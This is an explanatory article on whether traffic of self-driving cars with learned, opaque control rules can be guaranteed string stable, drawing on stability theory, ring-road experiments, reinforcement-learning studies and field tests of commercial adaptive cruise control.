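# Can traffic run by self-driving cars with learned, opaque decision rules be guaranteed stable?

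## What stable traffic means and what a guarantee would have to say

Traffic is stable when small disturbances in it die out and unstable when they grow. Engineers have studied traffic stability since the 1950s, at first for human drivers and later for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. Self-driving cars raise the question again because software now sets the speed and spacing of many vehicles, and much of it is trained on data. Nobody, including its makers, can tell by inspecting the trained software how it will respond. A company can test one such car thoroughly and still know little about how traffic made up of many of them will behave.

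### How a jam forms without an accident

In a busy lane where all the cars keep the same speed and distance, one driver slows down for a moment. The driver behind reacts a little late, finds the gap already too short, and has to slow down slightly more to restore it. The next driver slows down even more, and a few dozen cars back someone comes to a halt, though nothing blocked the road. Traffic researchers call this a phantom jam, and ring-road experiments have produced it with ordinary drivers on a track without a bottleneck. Nautilus' *Traffic Ghost Hunting* lists flaws in the asphalt, engine hiccups and half-seconds of inattention as triggers. No road is free of such disturbances, so whether a jam forms depends on whether the line of cars shrinks or magnifies them.

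Once formed, the jam travels backwards along the road as a wave. According to MIT's *Traffic Modeling*, a research page on phantom jams, such waves always move more slowly than the cars in them. Drivers therefore meet a sudden dense stretch, brake hard, and accelerate out at the front. The wave is very stable, even though the smooth flow it replaces is unstable, and only extremely cautious driving or thinner traffic removes it. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) reports that real waves move backwards at 10 to 20 km/h and that some have travelled up to 50 km. The flow out of a wave can fall up to 25% below the road's capacity, and the repeated braking uses more fuel and raises the risk of a crash.

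### Waves, oscillating choices and gridlock

Traffic can fail as a whole even when every car does what its designers intended. Growing waves are one example, and another can arise when drivers or navigation systems choose between routes. Suppose that 1,000 cars travel each morning on two parallel roads, and that each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. An even split gives everyone a 15-minute trip. If the split starts at 600 to 400, and half the drivers on the slower road switch to the faster one the next day, the first road carries 600 cars, then 300, then 650, then 325, and eventually swings permanently between about 667 and 333. Each switch was reasonable given the previous day's times, but the average trip is longer than with an even split. Better distance-keeping between cars would not stop these swings.

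Gridlock is a state in which vehicles block one another so that none can move. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a study of automated cars at junctions, describes the smallest case, a deadlock in which each vehicle waits for another until at least one gives way or backs up. On a street grid, queues can also block one another. A queue that reaches back to a junction stops cars from turning, and those cars hold up the traffic behind them. *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) explains that when this happens at four junctions at once, the standstill outlasts the traffic-light cycles. *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator* (2024) simulated rush hour in eight cities and found that gridlock generally began at junctions, however much road space the network had, and that clogged roads could take twice as long to clear as to fill.

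According to *Experiences with a simplified microsimulation for the Dallas/Fort Worth area*, an older simulation study, total gridlock in its strict form does not occur on real streets because drivers pull out into the oncoming lane or abandon their route. A car whose software never crosses the centre line cannot use the oncoming lane, so experience with human traffic may understate the risk of gridlock for automated fleets. Simulations can also understate this risk, because a traffic simulator such as SUMO can "teleport" a stuck vehicle past the obstruction. The 2019 spacing study used this feature after three full light cycles. We can learn little about gridlock from a simulated test unless its report states whether such a feature was on.

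### Rules for one car, patterns for many

A car-following rule sets a car's acceleration based on what the car can measure, usually the gap ahead, its own speed and the speed of the car in front. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules as short formulas with a handful of constants. A learned rule is fitted to data or to simulated experience through training. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Many learned driving rules come from reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in simulation by trial and error and receives a numerical reward at each step, for instance for a good speed at a safe distance. Training adjusts the weights so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely.

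The result is a black box, meaning that outsiders can observe its outputs but its inner workings are secret or too complex to read. Hand-written rules can be black boxes too. For example, the controllers in commercial cruise-control systems are not public (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*).

Motorway traffic is self-organising, meaning that its overall pattern comes from vehicles that each act on local information, without a central computer steering them. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) discusses traffic alongside flocks of starlings and the lanes that pedestrians form in a crowd, which are all group patterns that arise from simple interactions between neighbours. A pattern in the whole is called emergent if it is not visible in the rule of any one member.

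Learned rules can produce traffic patterns that nobody planned. In *Emergent Cooperative Driving Strategies for Stop-and-Go Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) trained cars that shared one network on a simulated 220-metre ring. They expected the cars to behave uniformly, but one car kept a large gap while the rest followed each other closely. The large gap absorbed disturbances before they could travel round the ring. When the researchers copied this arrangement into a standard hand-written rule with 20 cars, the wave faded and the average speed rose from about 3.7 to 4.1 m/s. Inspecting the network would hardly have revealed this useful pattern, and the same would hold for a harmful one.

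### Local stability and string stability

Two kinds of stability matter for a line of cars. Local stability means that a car following a leader at constant speed returns to steady following after a disturbance. String stability means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car, however long the line is. The disturbance grows when its gain, the size of a car's speed fluctuation divided by that of the car ahead, is above 1.

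Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* that local stability does not imply string stability. A car can recover from a disturbance and still pass a slightly larger one to the car behind it.

### A worked example

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe a cruise-control system by the following rule:

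acceleration = k1 · (gap − s0 − h · speed) + k2 · (speed of the car ahead − speed)

The constant s0 is the gap at standstill, and h is the time gap, the number of seconds the car would need to cover the gap beyond s0 at its present speed. The constant k1 sets how strongly the car corrects its distance, and k2 sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car in front.

Suppose that the line is moving steadily and the car ahead begins to vary its speed by a small amount w. Let u be the resulting change in the follower's speed and y the change in the gap. The constant s0 drops out, which leaves two equations (a prime marks a rate of change):

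u′ = k1 · (y − h·u) + k2 · (w − u)

y′ = w − u

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second removes the gap:

u″ + (k1·h + k2) · u′ + k1·u = k2·w′ + k1·w

If the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm of frequency ω, the follower ends up in the same rhythm, and the ratio of the two fluctuations is the disturbance gain:

gain² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1·h + k2)²·ω²)

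The gain stays at or below 1 as long as the numerator does not exceed the denominator. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by ω² turns this into

ω² + k1²·h² + 2·k1·k2·h − 2·k1 ≥ 0

The term ω² only helps, so the slowest rhythms are the hardest to damp. If the inequality is to hold for them as well, it must hold without ω². Dividing the rest by k1 gives the condition for string stability:

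k1·h² + 2·k2·h ≥ 2

With k1 = 0.1 and k2 = 0.5, the limit is a time gap of about 1.71 s. The last column below is for a speed of 90 km/h, cars 5 m long and a standstill gap of 3 m.

| Time gap h | k1·h² + 2·k2·h | Worst-case gain per car | Growth over 20 cars | Growth over 100 cars | Cars per lane and hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.4 | never above 1 | none | none | 1,550 |
| 1.5 s | 1.725 | 1.007 | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 1,980 |
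| 1 s | 1.1 | 1.056 | 3-fold | over 200-fold (nominal) | 2,730 |

In the middle row, where the time gap is 1.5 s, speed variations grow most when they are slow, at about one cycle a minute. If the car ahead varies its speed by 5 km/h at this rate, the follower varies by 5.04 km/h, a difference that no passenger would notice and hardly any single-car test would detect. A hundred cars further back, the variation has reached 10 km/h. Yet the car is locally stable in the strongest sense, because behind a steady leader it returns to its proper distance without oscillating.

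At 1 s, a speed variation of 5 km/h grows to 15 km/h within 20 cars. The 200-fold figure for 100 cars can't be taken literally, because the cars would come to a stop long before the variation grew that large, creating a stop-and-go wave, and the formula would no longer apply.

Longer gaps use more road space, as Gunter and colleagues note. In the table, lengthening the gap from 1 s to 2 s cuts lane capacity by more than two-fifths. A manufacturer or road authority that wants string stability from this rule has to accept that loss or raise k1 and k2, which makes the car react more sharply.

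### What is lost when the rule is a neural network

The derivation used the formula at every step, but the result depends only on three slopes, which measure how strongly the acceleration responds to the gap (f_s), to the car's own speed (f_v) and to the speed difference (f_Δ). For any smooth rule with these three inputs and slopes of sensible sign, the stability condition for small disturbances is f_v² − 2·f_v·f_Δ − 2·f_s ≥ 0. In the example, the slopes are k1, −k1·h and k2 at every speed, so one calculation covers the whole speed range.

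A neural network has no such constants, because its slopes change with the gap and speed. *Review of Learning-based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) concluded that the standard methods do not apply to learned driving rules because they lack an explicit formula. Researchers would have to approximate the learned rule with a simpler model and then run simulations.

Anyone who has a network's weights can still do part of the stability analysis. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, trained a small network to imitate a large language model's driving decisions. They computed the network's slopes by automatic differentiation, a method also used in training, and searched for its steady states, the combinations of gap and speed at which it neither accelerates nor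 brakes. One version of the network was locally stable but string unstable in all of these states.

A simulation gave the same result: when the leader of 100 identical cars slowed at 0.5 m/s² for three seconds and then recovered, the disturbance grew down the line. After Wang and colleagues added a penalty for string instability to the training, the network met the stability condition in every steady state and the same disturbance shrank. But the setting that best matched recorded human driving was still string unstable, so they had to accept a looser match to human driving to make the network stable.

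This improves on the position of 2019, but it gives less than the formula did. Slopes describe a network only close to a steady state, and hard braking takes the car well away from one. A search over steady states also leaves the points between the grid values unchecked. The network of Wang and colleagues has no memory, whereas a rule that uses past measurements or camera images needs more than three slopes. Zhou and colleagues argue that replacing a learned controller with a linear approximation introduces errors too large for rigorous verification, and that a stability term in the training reward does not guarantee stability. Even if they are right about proof, the slopes are still useful for finding faults, because a network that fails this test near a steady state will amplify some small disturbance.

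Without the weights, outsiders have fewer options, but they can fit a simple formula to measured driving and analyse that instead. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) did this for commercial cruise control. Developers can also restrict the network before training. The controller in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (2026) adds a learned correction to a conventional controller and caps the gain of that correction by design.

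### What a guarantee must name

A complete guarantee for the worked example would be that no regular speed fluctuation grows from one car to the next in a single lane of identical cars, however many there are. It would apply when each car has k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.5 and a time gap of 2 s, with no sensing delay and with engine and brakes inside their limits. Its basis would be a mathematical proof. The guarantee specifies a property, a range of conditions, a mix of vehicles, a number of vehicles and a basis. Changing any one of them can make it false.

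A guarantee must first specify the property it covers, because "string stable" has several meanings. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) describes a line of vehicles in which the peak of a disturbance grows with the number of vehicles while its total energy over time stays bounded. The line is therefore stable under the energy definition but not under the peak definition, which is the one that matters for avoiding a collision with the car in front. Korbmacher and colleagues give a stricter condition, under which disturbances die away along the line without any overshoot. For the values of k1 and k2 in the example, it requires a time gap of at least 2 s, so a car set to 1.8 s would meet the ordinary condition but fail the stricter one. Neither condition covers route choice or gridlock. A guarantee about those would have to specify, for instance, that the split between routes settles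 down, or that no closed loop of blocked vehicles can form.

The range of conditions covers speeds, disturbance sizes, and the state of sensors and brakes. Delay alone can make a result invalid. If the readings of the gap and of the leader's speed arrive τ seconds late, the condition for slow waves tightens to k1·h² + 2·k2·h − 2·τ·(k1·h + k2) ≥ 2, and the apparently safe time gap of 2 s no longer meets it once the delay exceeds about 0.29 s. Proofs about learned rules need further conditions. Zhou and colleagues prove their result only within a bounded operating region, and because they use a learned model of the vehicle, they also need a limit on how much the model can differ from the real vehicle.

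Real roads carry both human-driven and automated cars, and a result for identical cars does not transfer to this mix. Korbmacher and colleagues, in their study of the ring, use a condition that adds up the contributions of different cars. Applied to the rule above, it requires at least nine cars with a time gap of 2 s for every four with a time gap of 1 s. Some cars may then amplify a disturbance as long as others make up for it. *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) uses the term weak string stability for a version of this idea that compares cars further apart in the line and leaves the damping to the automated ones. Such a guarantee depends on which other vehicles are on the road, which a manufacturer does not control.

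The number of vehicles matters because a gain even slightly above 1 compounds from car to car. With a gain of 1.007, a test with eight followers would show growth of about 6%, which measurement error could easily hide. *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou, 2025) therefore defines string stability through a bound that must be the same for a line of any length. The paper proves that when each car reacts only to the one ahead, a gain of at most 1 for a single vehicle is enough. If cars also react to the one behind, it is enough for the gains in the two directions to add up to less than 1.

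The last part of a guarantee is its basis, which can be a proof or statistics. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to test. For a neural network, it usually needs a certificate, a mathematical function whose checked properties imply stability. A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions are accurate for real roads. Statistical testing needs no access to the decision rule, but it only bounds how often failures occur. A thousand independent runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of runs fail, and only for traffic like that in the runs. Even a long period without gridlock can be weak evidence of safety. In the network model of *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies* (2018), a gridlock that is possible at all will eventually occur and then never dissolve, but it may take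 an extremely long time to occur.

Monitoring provides a weaker guarantee, that someone or something will step in when trouble starts. A runtime monitor is a simple, checked program that watches a learned rule in use and overrides it when a condition fails. This works for dangers that show up in a single car, such as a gap that is too short. It works much less well for growing waves, because a car's own monitor can detect almost nothing when the car adds 0.7% to each disturbance. Detecting string instability in operation requires comparing measurements from many cars along the same stretch of road.

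## One automated car on a ring road

A ring road makes this comparison easy because one camera or scanner in the middle can follow every car at once. A ring has no entrances, exits or junctions, so any jam must come from the way the cars follow one another. Researchers have also used rings to show that one car driven differently can remove the waves that human drivers create.

### Waves from ordinary driving

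In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published the first such experiment. They spaced 22 cars evenly around a 230-metre single-lane track and asked the drivers to drive at a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in speed grew until a jam formed and travelled backwards round the track. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

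*Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) describes a follow-up with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring built in a baseball stadium. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars or fewer. Jams appeared with 28 or more, although smooth stretches still occurred with 28 to 30. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not fluctuate more even with 40 cars on the track. The analysis includes only the warm-up runs from that day, but the excluded runs suggest that the same cars on the same road can be stable or unstable depending on who drives them.

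### The Arizona experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment on a 260-metre ring at the University of Arizona and added a car that could control its own speed. They told the other drivers, who were university employees, to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to prioritise catching up whenever a gap opened. This kept the drivers from smoothing out the waves themselves.

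Each run began with people driving all the cars, and a wave appeared within one to three minutes. Then one car switched to a different method of speed control, while a person continued to steer it. The table compares the first period with a wave to the best period under the new method.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the ring | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Who or what controlled the speed | hand-written rule | trained human driver | hand-written rule |
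| Source of the target speed | outside observer | outside observer | the car's own average speed |
| Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Hard braking (events per car and km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

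In run A, speed variation fell by 81% and fuel use by 42.5%. The wave came back in runs A and B once the car returned to ordinary driving, which is good evidence that the car had caused the improvement. The exact percentages are less certain because there was only one run of each kind, and the best period in run A lasted 55 seconds. When the researchers later returned to the same setting, speed variation was 1.14 m/s instead of 0.64 m/s.

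The ring was also not especially crowded, and denser traffic may be harder to calm. The gap between bumpers averaged about 7.3 m, the same as on the Japanese ring with 28 cars, where jams were only just beginning to form.

### How the hand-written rule works

In run A, the automated car uses a rule called FollowerStopper, which keeps it at a fixed target speed whenever the gap ahead allows. When the car in front accelerates out of a jam, the automated car does not try to keep up with it, so a gap opens. When the car in front brakes for the next jam, the gap shrinks and the automated car hardly has to slow down. The drivers behind it can therefore keep a steadier speed.

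Three distances determine when the car must give up its target speed. Each has the form

distance = b + c² / (2·d)

where c is the speed at which the car is closing in on the one ahead, or zero if it is not closing in. The constant b is 4.5, 5.25 and 6 m for the three distances, and d is 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s². If the gap is below the shortest distance, the rule commands a stop, and above the longest it commands the target speed. In between, the commanded speed rises smoothly with the gap, from zero to the speed of the car ahead at the middle distance and from there to the target speed.

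Suppose the automated car is driving at its target of 7.5 m/s, 12 m behind a car doing 4.5 m/s. It is closing at 3 m/s, so the rule's three distances are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 m. The 12 m gap lies between the last two, so the rule commands about 5.8 m/s.

Whether the car suppresses the wave depends heavily on its target speed, which in run A came from outside the car. The target of 7.5 m/s almost exactly matched the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised it by just 0.5 m/s, to 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and the wave returned.

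In run C the car calculated its target speed from its average speed over the last 38 seconds, roughly the time for one lap. This method needed no outside help, but it damped the traffic less well. A second wave formed while the controller was on and then faded, and traffic flow fell slightly. Run B, in which a trained driver watched the speedometer, shows that the benefit comes from how the car is driven and does not require automation.

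### What theory proves about one controlled car

As a disturbance travels once round a ring, each car multiplies it by that car's gain. If the product of all the gains is at most 1 at every frequency, no wave can grow. One car with a very low gain can therefore offset many drivers whose gains are slightly above 1.

*Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018) proves that one controlled car can always stabilise a ring of identical human drivers, even when those drivers alone would produce waves. The only thing the car cannot influence is the sum of the gaps, which the length of the track fixes. The proof covers small disturbances and assumes the controlled car has the position and speed of every other car. It does not cover the Arizona car, because FollowerStopper did not have this information. *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed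 Traffic Flow* (2020) extends the result to human drivers who differ from one another, under a mild condition.

The theorem shows that a suitable controller exists, but the controller may have to react more strongly than a real car can. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2024) therefore limits the controller's settings. In its example, one automated car can stabilise at most 184 human drivers, and 400 drivers need three automated cars. Without these limits and without random disturbances, one automated car would be enough for any number of drivers.

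The figure of 184 follows from the gains. At the worst rhythm, a period of about 14 seconds, each human driver in the example amplifies a disturbance by 2.4%. Over 184 drivers this compounds to a factor of about 80, and the automated car shrinks the disturbance by a slightly larger factor.

A car that does this is hardly practical. The best controller in the example holds its own speed and barely responds to the car ahead. If traffic speeds up by 1 m/s, the controller's target gap grows by 199 m, and it takes minutes to correct an error in the gap. Bahavarnia and Taha describe a "huge gap" between their theory and practice.

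The results also depend on the model of human driving. Zheng and colleagues use a model in which drivers have a desired speed for every gap:

acceleration = α · (desired speed − speed) + β · (speed of the car ahead − speed)

Traffic with only human drivers is stable if α + 2β is at least twice the slope of the desired-speed curve, which is how much the desired speed rises for each extra metre of gap. In Bahavarnia and Taha's example, the drivers have α = 0.6 and β = 0.9, so α + 2β is 2.4. The desired-speed curve from Zheng and colleagues is steepest at a spacing of 20 m. Twice the slope there is 3.14, which is more than 2.4, so waves grow. The same drivers are stable at spacings below about 13 m and above about 27 m. With these values, the model would therefore predict smooth traffic on the first Japanese ring, which had a car every 10.5 m, but a jam formed there.

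In the simplest follow-the-leader model, which Piccoli describes, drivers match the speed of the car ahead and ignore the gap. Small disturbances never grow in this model, so an automated car has nothing to stabilise. Piccoli reproduced lasting waves with 22 simulated cars only by combining this model with one based on desired speeds. A proof about a ring road therefore applies to real traffic only as far as its driver model matches how people actually drive, and a company that wants to rely on such a proof has to measure that.

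### Wave damping as a learned behaviour

In 2017 researchers in California began to ask whether a program could discover such behaviour by itself. They built Flow, a software framework for simulating roads with both human-driven and automated cars and training the automated ones by reinforcement learning. *Flow* (2017) presents it as a way to find control rules for traffic too complicated for the usual mathematics.

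In *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) trained automated cars in three simulated settings to keep traffic as a whole moving fast. The learning method used no model of the traffic. On a single-lane ring, human drivers alone produced stop-and-go waves in which some cars halted. The automated cars learned to remove the waves, and adding more of them raised the average speed further. On a two-lane ring, a few automated cars spread across the lanes and stabilised both.

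In the third setting, a road that crosses itself, a single automated car learned to arrange the human drivers behind it so that they passed through the crossing efficiently. When the cars were automated, they learned to weave between one another at the crossing.

Wu and colleagues note that training produced strategies that engineers had already designed from models, and that the traffic exceeded a theoretical speed limit. To exceed it, the learned cars must have broken one of the assumptions behind the limit. One possible explanation is that a controlled car can raise the speed of a ring as well as steady it, as Zheng and colleagues later calculated. If the controlled car follows more closely than a human would, the other cars have more room.

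Wu and colleagues compared their results with existing stability theory, but in their summary of the study they report seeing stabilisation in simulation and give no proof for the trained network. The theorem for one controlled car does not supply that proof, because it shows that a stabilising controller exists, not that training has found one.

More recent work has the same limitation. Korbmacher and colleagues simulated cars, one of which learned to keep a large gap, but their mathematical explanation covers a simple linear model, not the network. In that model, stability depends on the sum of the squares of the time gaps, while average speed depends on their plain sum. For twenty cars with time gaps of 1 s, both sums are 20. If one car has a gap of 4 s and the others 0.84 s, the plain sum is still 20 but the sum of squares rises to about 29. This explains why one large gap can improve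 stability without lowering the average speed, but it does not establish that the network will keep the gap open in situations that were not part of its training.

### From the ring to an open road

In theory, a ring represents an endless straight road on which the same pattern of traffic repeats. The Arizona result therefore represents a road where about one car in 21 is automated, not a long line of traffic with a single automated car.

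The ring also gives the automated car repeated chances to absorb a wave, because any part that remains travels round the track and reaches the car again from the front. On a straight road, the wave passes the car once and continues backwards, where human drivers can amplify it again. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on a motorway near Nashville, where oscillations reappeared about 600 m behind a single controlled car.

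*Virtual Rings on Highways* (Molnár, Hopka and colleagues, 2022) proposes restoring the missing feedback by having a human-driven car further back radio its speed to the automated car, which takes it into account. In the paper's simulation, one automated car with this link calmed a line of cars better than a large share of automated cars without it. The method needs a suitably equipped car in the right place behind the automated one, which nobody can guarantee in ordinary traffic.

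Stern and colleagues point out that leaving a large gap ahead of a car encourages other drivers to change lanes into it, and each lane change can start a new wave. A lane change can also help, because it leaves extra space in the lane the car came from. Most of the proofs above assume a fixed order of cars, so they cannot represent either effect. According to Piccoli, a model with several lanes has to combine continuous quantities such as speed with discrete lane changes, which requires new mathematical tools. The two-lane result of Wu and colleagues is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation of a closed ring.

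On a motorway, the number of cars varies with demand and as cars enter and leave by ramps. On the Japanese ring, going from 25 cars to 28 turned smooth traffic into jams, and a busy on-ramp can add that many in a few minutes. The right target speed also changes, and Hayat and colleagues note that it is usually unknown on a motorway. The car in run C averaged over one lap, which has no direct equivalent on a road without laps. If more cars arrive than the road can carry, a queue will grow however smoothly everyone drives, which cannot happen on a closed ring.

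Researchers have since trained rules for some of these cases in simulation. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic* sets standard tasks, including damping waves at a merge and maintaining flow through a bottleneck, and reports scores averaged over 40 simulated runs. These scores are useful for comparing methods, but 40 runs are far too few to rule out occasional failures.

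## Commercial cruise control measured from outside

Researchers can't look inside the driving rules in cars on sale or rerun them as often as they like, as they can with rules they train in simulation. The most common of these commercial systems is adaptive cruise control, which reached the market in Japan in 1995 and is now available on most models. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) point out in *openACC* that manufacturers don't have to give any evidence of how it performs, because it counts as a comfort feature for which the driver is responsible. The rule is usually hand-written, but outsiders have to study it as they would a neural network they couldn't inspect, by watching what the car does.

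### From a recorded drive to a disturbance gain

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers on the US market. In each test, a lead car drove at preset speeds and the test car followed with its cruise control on, while GPS receivers recorded both. The lead car alternated between 89 and 79 km/h, then between 89 and 72 km/h, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In other runs, it stepped through speeds from 56 to 121 km/h, or slowed by 10 to 32 km/h for five seconds and then recovered.

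The researchers then assumed that each car obeys the cruise-control formula from the worked example, with a delay τ on what it senses about the car ahead. This leaves five unknown constants: k1, k2, the time gap h, the standstill gap and τ. A search program tried different values, simulated the follower behind the recorded leader, and kept the values that best reproduced the follower's recorded speed. The program used only part of the recordings. When the researchers checked the fitted values on the rest, the simulated speed was typically off by 0.1 to 0.8 m/s. The largest error in the gap on any single test, about 9.5 m, came from a hybrid hatchback that brakes well but accelerates weakly. Such a car is hard to fit because the formula uses the same constants for braking and accelerating.

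Once the constants are known, the stability condition can be checked and the disturbance gain calculated as in the worked example. The fourteen fits cover each car at its shortest and longest gap setting, and the table shows four of them. The last column includes the delay.

| Car and setting | k1 | k2 | Time gap h | Delay τ | k1·h² + 2·k2·h (must reach 2) | Worst-case gain per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
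| Full-size sedan, shortest | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.82 s | 0.95 s | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| Full-size sedan, longest | 0.012 | 0.167 | 2.05 s | 0.99 s | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| Compact SUV, longest | 0.022 | 0.221 | 1.85 s | 0.94 s | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Full-size SUV, shortest | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.55 s | 0.99 s | 0.30 | 1.7 |

All fourteen fits are string unstable by a wide margin. The condition requires 2, and none of the fits exceeds 0.9, even before any deduction for delay. The car in the worked example, with a time gap of 1 s and a worst-case gain of 1.056, was only mildly unstable by comparison.

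The sedan's longest gap setting more than doubles the time gap, but it also cuts k1 to a quarter and k2 to half, so the car reacts more weakly and loses most of the benefit of the longer gap. With k1 and k2 at their values for the shortest setting, the sedan would need a time gap of about 3.5 s to be string stable.

### Seven identical cars in a line

A fitted formula only approximates the real software, so Gunter and colleagues checked it on the road. They put seven of the sedans in a line at 80 km/h, all at the shortest following setting, behind a computer-controlled lead car that slowed to 71 km/h. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it. The last one dropped below 40 km/h, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and its driver had to take over. The slowdown grew from about 10 km/h to about 40 km/h along the line, an average increase of 23% per car.

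The fitted formula understated the problem, predicting growth to only 34 km/h. One possible reason is that the fitted delays were too short. The search allowed at most 1 s, and four of the fourteen fits ended within 0.06 s of that limit, so the real delays may be longer.

These tests do not show whether cruise control is worse than a human driver. Gunter and colleagues had earlier tested a single electric luxury sedan and found it string unstable too, but they cautioned in that study that human driving may also be string unstable. The ring-road experiments support this.

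### The European tests

OpenACC is a public database of car-following experiments run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its first version covers 11 cars with cruise control and three rounds of tests. The first round, on Italian motorways in late 2018, used lines of two or three cars. Passengers felt uncomfortable when the lead car changed speed, because the car behind reacted late and then braked hard. The researchers therefore returned in 2019 with five cars of different makes.

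On that second trip they used the shortest gap settings, with time gaps of 1.1 to 1.5 s, to stop other drivers from cutting in. A disturbance from the lead car grew as it passed down the line, but when people drove the same line by hand, they absorbed it. Makridis and colleagues explain that a commercial system senses only one or two cars ahead, whereas an attentive driver in dense traffic sees many more and can ease off early. The comparison is limited because it rests on a few drivers who knew they were part of an experiment.

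The third round took place on a 5.7 km test track in Sweden, with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm. An Audi A8 led four other cars at 90 to 100 km/h on the straights and 50 to 60 km/h in the curves. The Audi's driver created a disturbance by lowering the cruise control's set speed and then raising it again. The table gives the time gap each car kept most often.

| Car | Shortest time gap | Longest time gap | Response time |
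|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | 1.3 s | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| BMW X5 | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Mercedes A-Class | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Audi A6 | 1.2 s | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |

The researchers found each car's response time by shifting the record of its acceleration against the record of its speed difference to the car ahead, and taking the shift at which the two matched best. At the shortest setting, every car's response time was longer than the time gap it kept. Emergency braking is a separate system and can react faster.

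The line was again string unstable, especially at short gaps. In one run, the last car's time to collision, which is the time until impact if it and the car ahead kept their speeds, fell to 4 s. That is well above the 1.5 s usually considered risky. But the time shrank from car to car, and Makridis and colleagues expect that it would have become dangerously short in a longer line, even though the leader braked very gently.

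Korbmacher and colleagues review such studies and conclude that commercial systems are not string stable because manufacturers put comfort and smooth driving first, which makes the cars slow to respond. They also describe a seven-car trip of almost 500 km on public roads, in which lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk rear-end collisions.

According to the review, longer gaps promoted string stability in the OpenACC data, whereas Gunter and colleagues found instability at every setting. The tests differed in both the cars and the disturbances. With the constants fitted at its longest setting, the American sedan reduces regular speed oscillations with periods shorter than about 45 seconds and amplifies only slower ones. A short line of cars tested with quick speed changes could therefore look stable even though the same cars would amplify slower oscillations.

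### Newer driver-assistance systems

In November 2023 the Joint Research Centre drove three cars with more advanced assistance, including automatic lane changes, for about 3,000 km in Germany. One driver noticed that the car never settled at a constant speed behind another, so the team changed its plans and had a lead car hold its speed for long stretches. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) analysed 40 of these stretches in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*. The following car's speed swung about 0.9 m/s above and below its average once every 27 seconds, and the swings did not die out.

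This car failed the weaker requirement of local stability, which the cars in the earlier tests had met. Its swings were nearly the same size on 40 occasions, which the fitted formula cannot easily reproduce. In a linear formula, swings shrink or grow unless the constants lie exactly on the boundary between the two. The steady size suggests that the formula leaves out some feature, such as a threshold below which the software ignores an error.

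The defect increased a single car's fuel use by about 1%. In a simulated line of 20 cars whose leader had the same swing, the typical acceleration more than doubled. Donà and colleagues note that real cars may ignore small speed changes and so react less. On the road, the car behind the faulty one did not damp the swing.

Production cars with learned driving rules are also common now. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network that controls the car from camera images. Millions of cars supplied its training data. No one seems to have published measurements of how this network passes disturbances along a line of cars, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence.

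The outside tests of Tesla cars published in 2025 did not measure stability. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Full Self-Driving passed all ten staged encounters with another vehicle on a test site, at about 32 km/h. Those encounters test whether the car gives way in time, and a car can do that perfectly while passing on a larger version of every slowdown to the traffic behind it.

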